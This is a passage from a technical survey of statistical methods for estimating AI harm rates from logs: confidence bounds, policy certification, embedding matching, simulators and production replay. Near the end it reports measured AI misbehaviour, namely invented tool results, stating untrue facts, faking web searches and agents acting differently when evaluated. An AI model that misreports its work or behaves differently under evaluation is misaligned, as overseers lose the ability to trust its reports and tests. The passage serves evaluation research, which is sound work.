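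Over a long horizon, the analyst can correct each turn's label before computing the temporal-difference residual. Let Ĥ be the judge's label, let L be 1 if a human also labelled the turn and 0 otherwise, and let c be the known chance of human labelling. The corrected label is

H̃ = Ĥ + (L/c) × (H − Ĥ)

Averaged over the random choice of turns to label, H̃ equals H, even if the judge is inaccurate. It can therefore replace H in the one-step correction, where 1/c multiplies the visitation ratio. If humans label 1% of turns and a turn has a visitation ratio of 10, any judge error on that turn is multiplied by 1,000 when a human labels it. For a fixed number of labels, variance is lowest when each turn's chance of being labelled is proportional to its visitation ratio times the typical size of the judge's error. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier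 Evaluation* (2026) uses the same inverse weighting when the labelled records differ systematically from the rest.

### An upper confidence bound

A release decision usually needs an upper bound on the harm rate as well as an estimate. The following procedure gives a one-sided 95% bound on the long-run rate when the log contains N independent conversations.

1. Fix the target policy, the definition of harm, γ and any cap on the weights before computing the estimate.
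2. Fit Q̂ and ω̂ with cross-fitting, splitting the log by conversation.
3. For conversation i, with Tᵢ turns, add up the weighted residuals ω̂ × (H̃ + γV̂(S′) − Q̂), and call the sum Dᵢ.
4. Let C be the sum of all the Dᵢ divided by the total number of turns. This is the one-step correction, and adding it to the plug-in estimate gives Ĵ.
5. Give each conversation the score

   uᵢ = (1−γ)V̂(Sᵢ₀) + (Dᵢ − C × Tᵢ)/T̄

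   where Sᵢ₀ is its opening context and T̄ is the average number of turns. The standard error is the standard deviation of these scores divided by √N.
6. Report Ĵ + 1.645 standard errors.
7. Run the whole procedure on simulated logs with a known harm rate, and count how often the bound is at least as high as the truth.

Subtracting C × Tᵢ in step 5 accounts for random variation in conversation length. Using one score per conversation, rather than one per turn, can greatly affect coverage. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) tested a different kind of bound on robot-control data, aiming for 95% coverage. Treating whole runs as the units gave 95.7% coverage, but cutting the runs into chunks and treating those as independent lowered it to 91.8% and 83.9%.

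The bound accounts only for sampling noise, so it still relies on the product condition. Its normal approximation also requires enough harmful records in the log. With equal weights and no harm model, the bound covers the true harm rate only about 80% of the time when the expected number of harmful records is 3, and 93% when it is 10. With fewer than about 10 harmful records, a bound based on the exact count and the largest weight is safer.

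The simulated harm should be as rare as the real one, because a procedure that works at a harm rate of 5% can fail at 0.01%. With 500 simulated logs, the estimated coverage of a 95% interval has a standard error of about one percentage point. The simulated logs can be drawn from real records. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) treats 4,961 real coding sessions as the entire population and draws 1,000 samples of 3,000 sessions each. It can then check its upper bound on the probability of unseen failure types against the exact value.

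### Certifying the chosen policy

Choosing the policy with the lowest estimate makes that estimate too low on average. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true harm rate of 0.5%, and their estimates have independent standard errors of 0.1 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.31%. A confidence interval around it that ignores the selection will miss the true rate more often than its confidence level implies.

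Shihab and colleagues' StepCOPS avoids this problem by proposing a guarantee for each policy on one set of data and testing it on another. They compared six language models, each with two system prompts and two sampling settings, for a total of 24 configurations. A jury of three models scored every response from 0 to 100, with higher scores better. They aimed to choose a configuration and certify a score that at most 10% of its responses would fall below.

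1. On 4,000 prompts, take each configuration's 7.5th-percentile score as its proposed floor.
2. On 2,500 fresh prompts, count the responses below that floor, and use an exact binomial test of whether the true share is 10% or more.
3. Sort the 24 p-values. Compare the smallest with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23 and so on, and stop at the first failure. This is Holm's method, which keeps the chance of certifying even one false floor at or below 5%.
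4. Choose the certified configuration with the highest floor. If no floor passes or the highest is below a minimum set in advance, certify nothing.

In 500 repetitions, the chosen configuration's floor was valid 96.4% of the time, and the procedure certified nothing in 2.4%. The choice of target also mattered, because the configuration with the highest average score (82.4) ranked 18th by 10th percentile (49.6). The configuration that StepCOPS usually chose had a lower average (78.6) but a higher 10th percentile (65.1).

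The certificate covers the jury's scores on fresh responses to a fixed set of benchmarks. It doesn't bound a harm rate, and Shihab and colleagues caution that no automatic judge is conservative for true harm in every case. The method also can't make up for missing coverage. They construct two environments that produce identical logs but opposite results for an action the logs never contain, so no procedure that uses only the logs can certify anything better than the worst possible outcome.

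The same testing scheme could certify a harm rate if humans labelled fresh responses. Certifying a rate below 0.1% for one policy chosen in advance requires about 3,000 responses, none of them harmful. If there are 24 candidates to choose from, the first to pass would need about 6,200, which roughly doubles the labelling per candidate.

### Policies trained on the same logs

Training on the evaluation log creates a similar bias, but the search covers far more candidate policies. Suppose a log of 10,000 replies contains 20 harmful ones, and training teaches the new policy never to give those exact replies. Their weights become zero, so the weighted estimate of the policy's harm rate is zero, even if it gives slightly reworded replies that are just as harmful.

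Ordinary cross-fitting doesn't remove this bias, because the policy has learned from every record. The simplest remedy is to hold out some conversations before training and use them only for evaluation, not for tuning prompts or choosing among checkpoints. The resulting confidence interval is for the trained policy's harm rate, whether or not that policy is the best one available.

The bias can disappear in large samples. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, note that an analyst can learn and evaluate a policy on the same independent records if one policy is uniquely best and the class of policies isn't too complex. With enough data, random errors rarely change which policy is chosen. Their method also works when policies tie for best, because it repeatedly learns a policy from past records and evaluates it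 on later ones. It estimates how much the best policy improves on a baseline, even if the experiment gradually stops trying some actions. However, it covers only single decisions.

### The value of the best possible policy

A developer might also want to estimate the best value any policy could achieve, rather than the value of a fixed policy. This is rarely useful for harm alone, because refusing every request may give the lowest harm rate. It is more informative when the outcome combines usefulness with harm, so for the rest of this section the outcome is a reward, and higher is better.

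The value of the best policy is hard to estimate when policies tie. If two policies have the same true value and independent estimates with standard error s, the larger estimate is too high by 0.56s on average. Collecting more data shrinks the bias and the standard error at the same rate, so the bias stays at 0.56 standard errors. The one-step correction cannot remove it, because the correction relies on a derivative and the maximum of two values has no derivative where they are equal.

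Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, replace the maximum with a weighted average:

Σ uₐ exp(βuₐ) / Σ exp(βuₐ)

where uₐ is the expected reward of action a. A larger β puts more weight on the best action. When all the actions are tied, the average equals the maximum exactly, so smoothing adds no bias where the corner would cause trouble. If β grows at a suitable rate with the sample, the method gives valid intervals for one or two decisions, even when many people would do equally well under either action.

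*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* shows that, over an infinite horizon with discounting, ties for the best policy are harmless only when all the tied policies have the same influence function. Its method learns a policy from earlier episodes and evaluates it on later ones, which loses some precision but keeps the intervals valid when there are ties.

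Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning*, study the undiscounted long-run average. They point out that learning a policy and then applying the usual doubly robust correction corrects only the evaluation step, so any gap between the learned policy and the best one remains. They therefore put the softmax average inside the Bellman equation, so that the same Q determines the policy and predicts its future reward. The weights in their correction account for how an error in Q changes both the predicted reward and the policy's choices.

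In simulations with 100 states, 100 actions and five equally good actions in every state, the proposed intervals covered the true best value about as often as they should. Intervals built by first learning a policy and then correcting its value missed too often, even with long runs.

Lu and colleagues also applied the method to records of GPT-4o using software tools. The data covered 37 tasks with eight attempts each, giving 296 episodes and 1,047 steps. The state included the type of task, the progress so far and whether the agent had already called a tool, and the reward was the increase in progress. Because attempts at the same task resemble one another, the researchers split the data by task and computed standard errors by task.

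For one-step tasks, the new estimates stayed close to a reference value of 0.9825, while the learn-then-correct method was well below it. For longer tasks, where the reference was 0.4386, the new estimates were less certain but stayed on a similar scale. The learn-then-correct method's fitted Q values sometimes reached 10,000 to 100,000 on these tasks.

This is good evidence that the new method is more stable, but weaker evidence that it is accurate. The reference values came from a model fitted to the same records, so agreement with them doesn't show that an agent could achieve those rewards. The theory also requires the data to cover every combination of state and action, which these records can't do because the 30 states and 36 actions make 1,080 combinations, more than the number of recorded steps.

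## Trials on language models and AI agents

Lu and colleagues had to reduce GPT-4o's tool-use records to 30 states and 36 actions before they could apply their method. Every trial on language models requires a choice about how to define states and actions, and that choice largely determines which conditions will be hard to meet.

### Choosing the action and the state

An action can be a token, a whole reply, a decision about tools or style, or the choice of which model answers.

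| Action | Overlap | What the state must contain | If the interface hides probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Good at each step unless top-p sampling removes tokens, but the weights multiply over thousands of steps | All the text so far | No token weights |
| Whole reply | Poor for long replies | The conversation so far | The analyst must estimate the ratio from samples |
| Tool or style | Usually good | Whatever influenced the choice or affects what follows | A classifier can estimate the probabilities from the log |
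| Model | Good among models already in use, none for a new one | Whatever the user or router based the choice on | Little is lost, because the relevant probability is the user's or router's |

Treating each token as an action makes transitions within a reply very simple, because the next state is the old text plus the new token. But it also lengthens the horizon. If harm one reply later counts 0.99 times as much and replies are 1,000 tokens long, the discount factor per token is about 0.99999. The effective horizon is then about 100,000 actions, compared with 100 when each reply is one action.

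Coarser actions avoid these extreme weights, and in one common design nothing is lost. Suppose a controller picks a tool or style h with probability b(h | s), and a fixed language model then writes reply y with probability g(y | s, h). If the new policy changes only the controller, the weight of a logged turn is

π(h | s) g(y | s, h) / [b(h | s) g(y | s, h)] = π(h | s) / b(h | s)

The language model's probabilities cancel out of the weight, however long the reply is. If the old controller chose a detailed style half the time and the new one chooses it 80% of the time, a detailed reply has a weight of 1.6. If the developer also replaces the language model, the old and new models' probabilities no longer cancel, and leaving them out has the same drawback as grouping replies into categories.

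Using the full conversation as the state brings back the product of weights. Using a summary instead improves overlap but may omit information that the Markov or ignorability assumption requires.

Many interfaces return text without its probability. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists closed commercial interfaces, deleted checkpoints and hidden tokenizers among the obstacles to obtaining these probabilities. Without them, an analyst can't rely on exact reply weights to remove the bias and can't check overlap directly.

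One substitute is a classifier trained to tell the new model's replies from the old one's. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and assigns probability c that a reply came from the new model, the estimated weight for that reply is c/(1 − c). The weight is 49 at c = 0.98 and 99 at c = 0.99, so when c is near 1, a small error in it can roughly double a record's influence.

### A health coach with seven users

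Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied a web-based coach with a fixed language model. Seven students talked to the coach about their own health data and rated 280 of its 350 replies from one to five stars. Each action was a coarse choice of tool (none, web search, code or email) and style (concise or detailed). The state summarized the dialogue, recent tool results and the user's characteristics.

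The researchers estimated the logging probabilities with classifiers and capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.157 for tools and 0.050 for style. A gap of 0.157 can more than double a weight. If the coach used a tool 30% of the time in some situation but the classifier estimated 14.3%, the weight for a policy that always uses one would be 7.0 instead of 3.3.

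They scored tool success and engagement with self-normalised weighting, and satisfaction with the one-response doubly robust formula. For satisfaction, they also divided each prediction error by the estimated chance that the user would rate that turn. The total weights each part according to the user's health literacy.

| Policy | Tool and engagement score | Satisfaction (standardised) | Weighted total (95% interval) |
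|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Rules adjusted for health literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using a tool had the highest total but did worse than never using one on both unweighted scores, so its lead depends on the weights used in the total. The estimated effects also differed widely between groups, which the average doesn't show. Compared with never using a tool, always using one lowered satisfaction by 1.436 for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, but raised it by 0.525 for users with high literacy and low confidence. However, the four groups had only seven users in total, so at least one group had no more than one person.

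Ozolcer and Bae evaluated one turn at a time and did not claim to give an unbiased long-horizon value. This matters because the pilot conversations changed as they went on. Average ratings fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 from turn 15 onward, and tool use fell from a peak of 70% to 26%. A coach that always used tools would have produced late conversations unlike those in the log. The scores measured usefulness and satisfaction, not dangerous advice, and the researchers did not compare the corrected satisfaction estimates with uncorrected ones.

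### Logs in which users chose the model

When users choose which model to use, harm rates estimated from the log can be biased even for a single reply. Suppose half of users are vulnerable in a way the log doesn't record. Model A always gives one reply and model B another, and each reply harms 10% of vulnerable users and 2% of others. If 80% of vulnerable users choose A and 80% of the others choose B, the logged harm rate is 8.4% for A and 3.6% for B, although either model would harm 6% of users if everyone used it. A harm classifier trained on this log would rate A's reply as more than twice as dangerous as B's.

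Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show how a small randomised experiment can solve this problem. Let r(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment when the context is x and the reply is m. The value of model a in context x is then

q(x, a) = average of r(x, M), with M generated by replaying model a on x

The argument has four steps.

1. Random assignment makes the choice of model independent of the user's hidden traits.
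2. A reply depends only on the recorded context and the model, so in the experiment it is also independent of those traits. Each r(x, m) therefore averages over the right mix of users.
3. If the same reply affects the same kind of user in the same way outside the experiment, r still applies there.
4. Replay supplies the replies each model would give. Averaging over contexts gives the model's overall value, provided the experiment's contexts represent the target population.

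This argument doesn't depend on the log of users' own choices, but the log can reduce the estimation error. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six ways of fitting r. One uses only the experiment, and another uses only the log. The other four use the log to learn a compact description of the text, to provide a first prediction that the experiment corrects, or to add records to the fit. The correction resembles a doubly robust one, but it changes the individual predictions and can be partial, with its strength tuned on the experiment. The comparison therefore doesn't test the one-step correction of the final average.

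The researchers tested the methods on partly simulated data and on stored outputs from summarisation and coding tasks. They measured how much worse the recommended model was than the best one, not how often it caused harm. No method performed best in every test, and the results depended on how much randomised data was available and how closely patterns in the log matched the reward.

The theorem covers only a single round of generation by models included in the experiment. It also requires that the experiment could have produced the replayed replies. Before releasing a new model, a developer would therefore need to include it in a small trial or assume that r extends to its replies.

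### Matching replies by meaning

OTROPE, which Xiang and colleagues use to carry human labels from an old model's replies to a new one's, needs no reply probabilities. It represents each prompt and reply as a point in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. It then chooses weights for the labelled old replies so that moving the weighted points onto the new replies costs as little as possible. The estimate is

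average judge score on new replies + Σᵢ wᵢ × (human label − judge score on old reply i)

The weights can take any nonnegative values that sum to 1, so the exact solution assigns each new reply's whole share to the nearest labelled old reply. If 50 of 1,000 new replies are nearest to the same old reply, that old reply has a weight of 0.05. If a human labelled it harmful and the judge scored it zero, that one label raises the estimated harm rate by five percentage points. In practice, the researchers use a smoothed version that spreads each share over several old replies.

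The method works if the judge's error varies smoothly in the embedding space. If the error changes by at most L per unit of distance and the average distance moved is W, the remaining bias from the mismatch is at most L × W. This condition may fail for harm, because a safe instruction and a dangerous one can differ by a single word. Liu and colleagues point out that two texts differing only in a negation may be close in a general-purpose embedding yet lead to entirely different outcomes.

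The main tests estimated how often people preferred a model's reply to an opponent's. In one, the target was a mixture of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human-written replies, with 1,600 labelled replies from other models. The table gives the mean absolute error in the estimated win rate when small language models were the judges.

| Estimate | Judges combined with learned weights | Judges combined by majority vote |
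|---|---|---|
| Judges alone, no correction | 0.256 | 0.296 |
| Weighted human labels, no judges | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| Doubly robust, with estimated probability ratios | 0.129 | 0.123 |
| Correction with equal weights | 0.105 | 0.097 |
| OTROPE | 0.071 | 0.066 |

Even the least accurate correction roughly halved the error of the judges alone. This is direct evidence that correction can help with language models. Equal weights did better than the estimated ratios, which suggests that the ratios added more error than they removed. OTROPE had the lowest average error, but its error had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across ten repetitions, compared with less than 0.01 for the other corrections, so it may not be the most accurate in a single evaluation.

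OTROPE's accuracy also depended on the embedding. In a test on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots, Xiang and colleagues replaced the neural embedding with weighted word counts. With majority voting, OTROPE's error for GPT-4 rose from 0.029 to 0.114, slightly above the doubly robust estimate's 0.105. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, its error fell from 0.013 to 0.007.

The theory gives a weaker form of double robustness than the usual one. The estimate converges if either the matching or the judge becomes accurate, but the proved rates don't establish that the two errors multiply to give root-n accuracy. If the embedding has 10 dimensions, one term in the bound shrinks only as N^(−1/10), where N is the number of new replies. The work covers only single replies, and the researchers leave multi-turn interactions for later.

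### Simulating the agent's environment

Liu and colleagues use the log to build a simulator for whole tasks. An encoder turns each observation, such as a web page, into a list of numbers. A diffusion model uses the history and the agent's latest action to generate the numbers for the next observation, starting from random noise and removing it in steps. An adapter converts these numbers into a form the agent can read, the agent acts, and another network predicts the reward. The average total reward over many simulated runs is a plug-in estimate, with no correction from the log.

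Generating a whole observation at once prevents an early wrong token from corrupting the rest of that observation, but errors can still build up from turn to turn.

The tests covered question answering, science tasks, household tasks described in text, and online shopping. The researchers gave each released agent a 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of acting at random at each step, then ran all five versions in the real environment. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual task reward, where 1 means the order was exactly right and 0 means no relationship.

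| Estimator | Mean over six comparisons | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion simulator | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Simple value model | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Plain weighting | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The doubly robust baseline had access to the logging model's token probabilities, but it still multiplied weights along each run. In the household tasks, the logarithm of the weight reached a magnitude of 35, or a factor of about 10¹⁵. The baseline's poor ranking is therefore evidence against multiplying weights over long runs of text, but not against corrections that use visitation ratios. The researchers did not test whether adding a correction to the simulator's own estimate would help.

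Ranking these agents may also have been easier than ranking real releases. In five of the six comparisons, the five policies differed only in how often they acted at random, so ranking them from least to most random might have worked well too. The sixth comparison ranked ten policies based on two agents, and the simulator's correlation was 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 1.00. Rank correlation can be perfect even when every estimate is ten times too high, so these results provide little information about absolute harm rates.

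The simulator could also distort a harm rate because it gives too much weight to observations after which the target agent is likely to take the actions that appear in the model of the log. In reality, changing the agent doesn't change how the environment responds to a given history and action. The distortion arises because the formula multiplies by the target policy's action probabilities without dividing by the logging policy's, which Liu and colleagues treat as unknown. If the formula also divided by those, and there were full overlap, the extra factor would average exactly 1 and drop out.

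Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to an ordinary page or an error message, and one more action follows. After an ordinary page, both policies always take the same action. After an error, both choose among four actions with equal probability. The extra factor is 1 for the ordinary page and 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25 for the error. At full strength, the simulator would produce errors in 20% of runs instead of 50%, even though the two policies are identical. If harm occurs only after errors, the estimated harm rate would be 60% too low.

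The feature improved the rankings. In single-seed tests, removing it lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.30 for shopping and from 1.00 to 0.90 for science tasks. The feature may compensate for other errors in the simulator. Better rankings of task reward don't show that the simulator reproduces rare failures at the right frequency.

### Replaying production conversations

Of these trials, OpenAI's replay of production conversations comes closest to estimating a harm rate before release. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and forecast each rate from regenerated replies.

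When the production rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from difficult prompts. It was less successful at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did better than assuming the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in production | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
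|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting facts the model's reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows that replay is worth doing, since anyone relying on the old rate would have missed a threefold increase. The calculator forecast was 21 times too low, mainly because the replay environment differed from production.

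A developer could estimate this error by replaying the old model too and subtracting its replay rate from its production rate, then add the difference to the new model's forecast. For harassment, the adjusted forecast is 36.5 + (56.0 − 37.6) = 54.9 per 100,000, which is closer to the actual 63.4 than the original 36.5 was. But across the nine disallowed-content categories with published figures, the adjustment improves four GPT-5.4 forecasts and worsens four. Like a judge correction taken from another model, it works only if the error is similar for both models.

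Outsiders can use public conversations instead. OpenAI used five of its models to regenerate the last reply in about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues covering three models, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems. To avoid running an unreleased model on live systems, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original run, the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network access. A detector compared real and simulated continuations of about 120,000 internal coding runs and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.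 When the simulator lacked the extra information, the detector made this mistake 11.6% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast made by replaying internal coding traffic. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Realistic contexts matter because agents can behave differently in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six succeeded less often in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing what the evaluation measured shifted success rates substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions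 having opposite effects. A failure rate from tests, or from audit probes that resemble tests, may therefore overstate the failure rate in production.

In replay, every reply comes from the new model, so replay needs no reply weights, but the contexts still come from the old model's conversations. If a new agent tends to make a mistake at turn 10 and delete files at turn 50 while trying to fix it, replaying turn 50 of the old agent's runs won't reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues measured the effect of old contexts only after release, by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's.

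In principle, the visitation ratio could adjust for this difference before release. In the two-state conversation, replay would give the old policy's rate of 0.0024, and reweighting the replayed turns by the state part of the ratio would give the true long-run rate of 0.0057. Fitting that ratio requires both sampled replies from the new model and logged user reactions to similar replies, and replay provides only the sampled replies. If the new model produces a reply that the old one almost never produced, replay can show whether the reply itself is harmful, but the log has little evidence of what users would do next.
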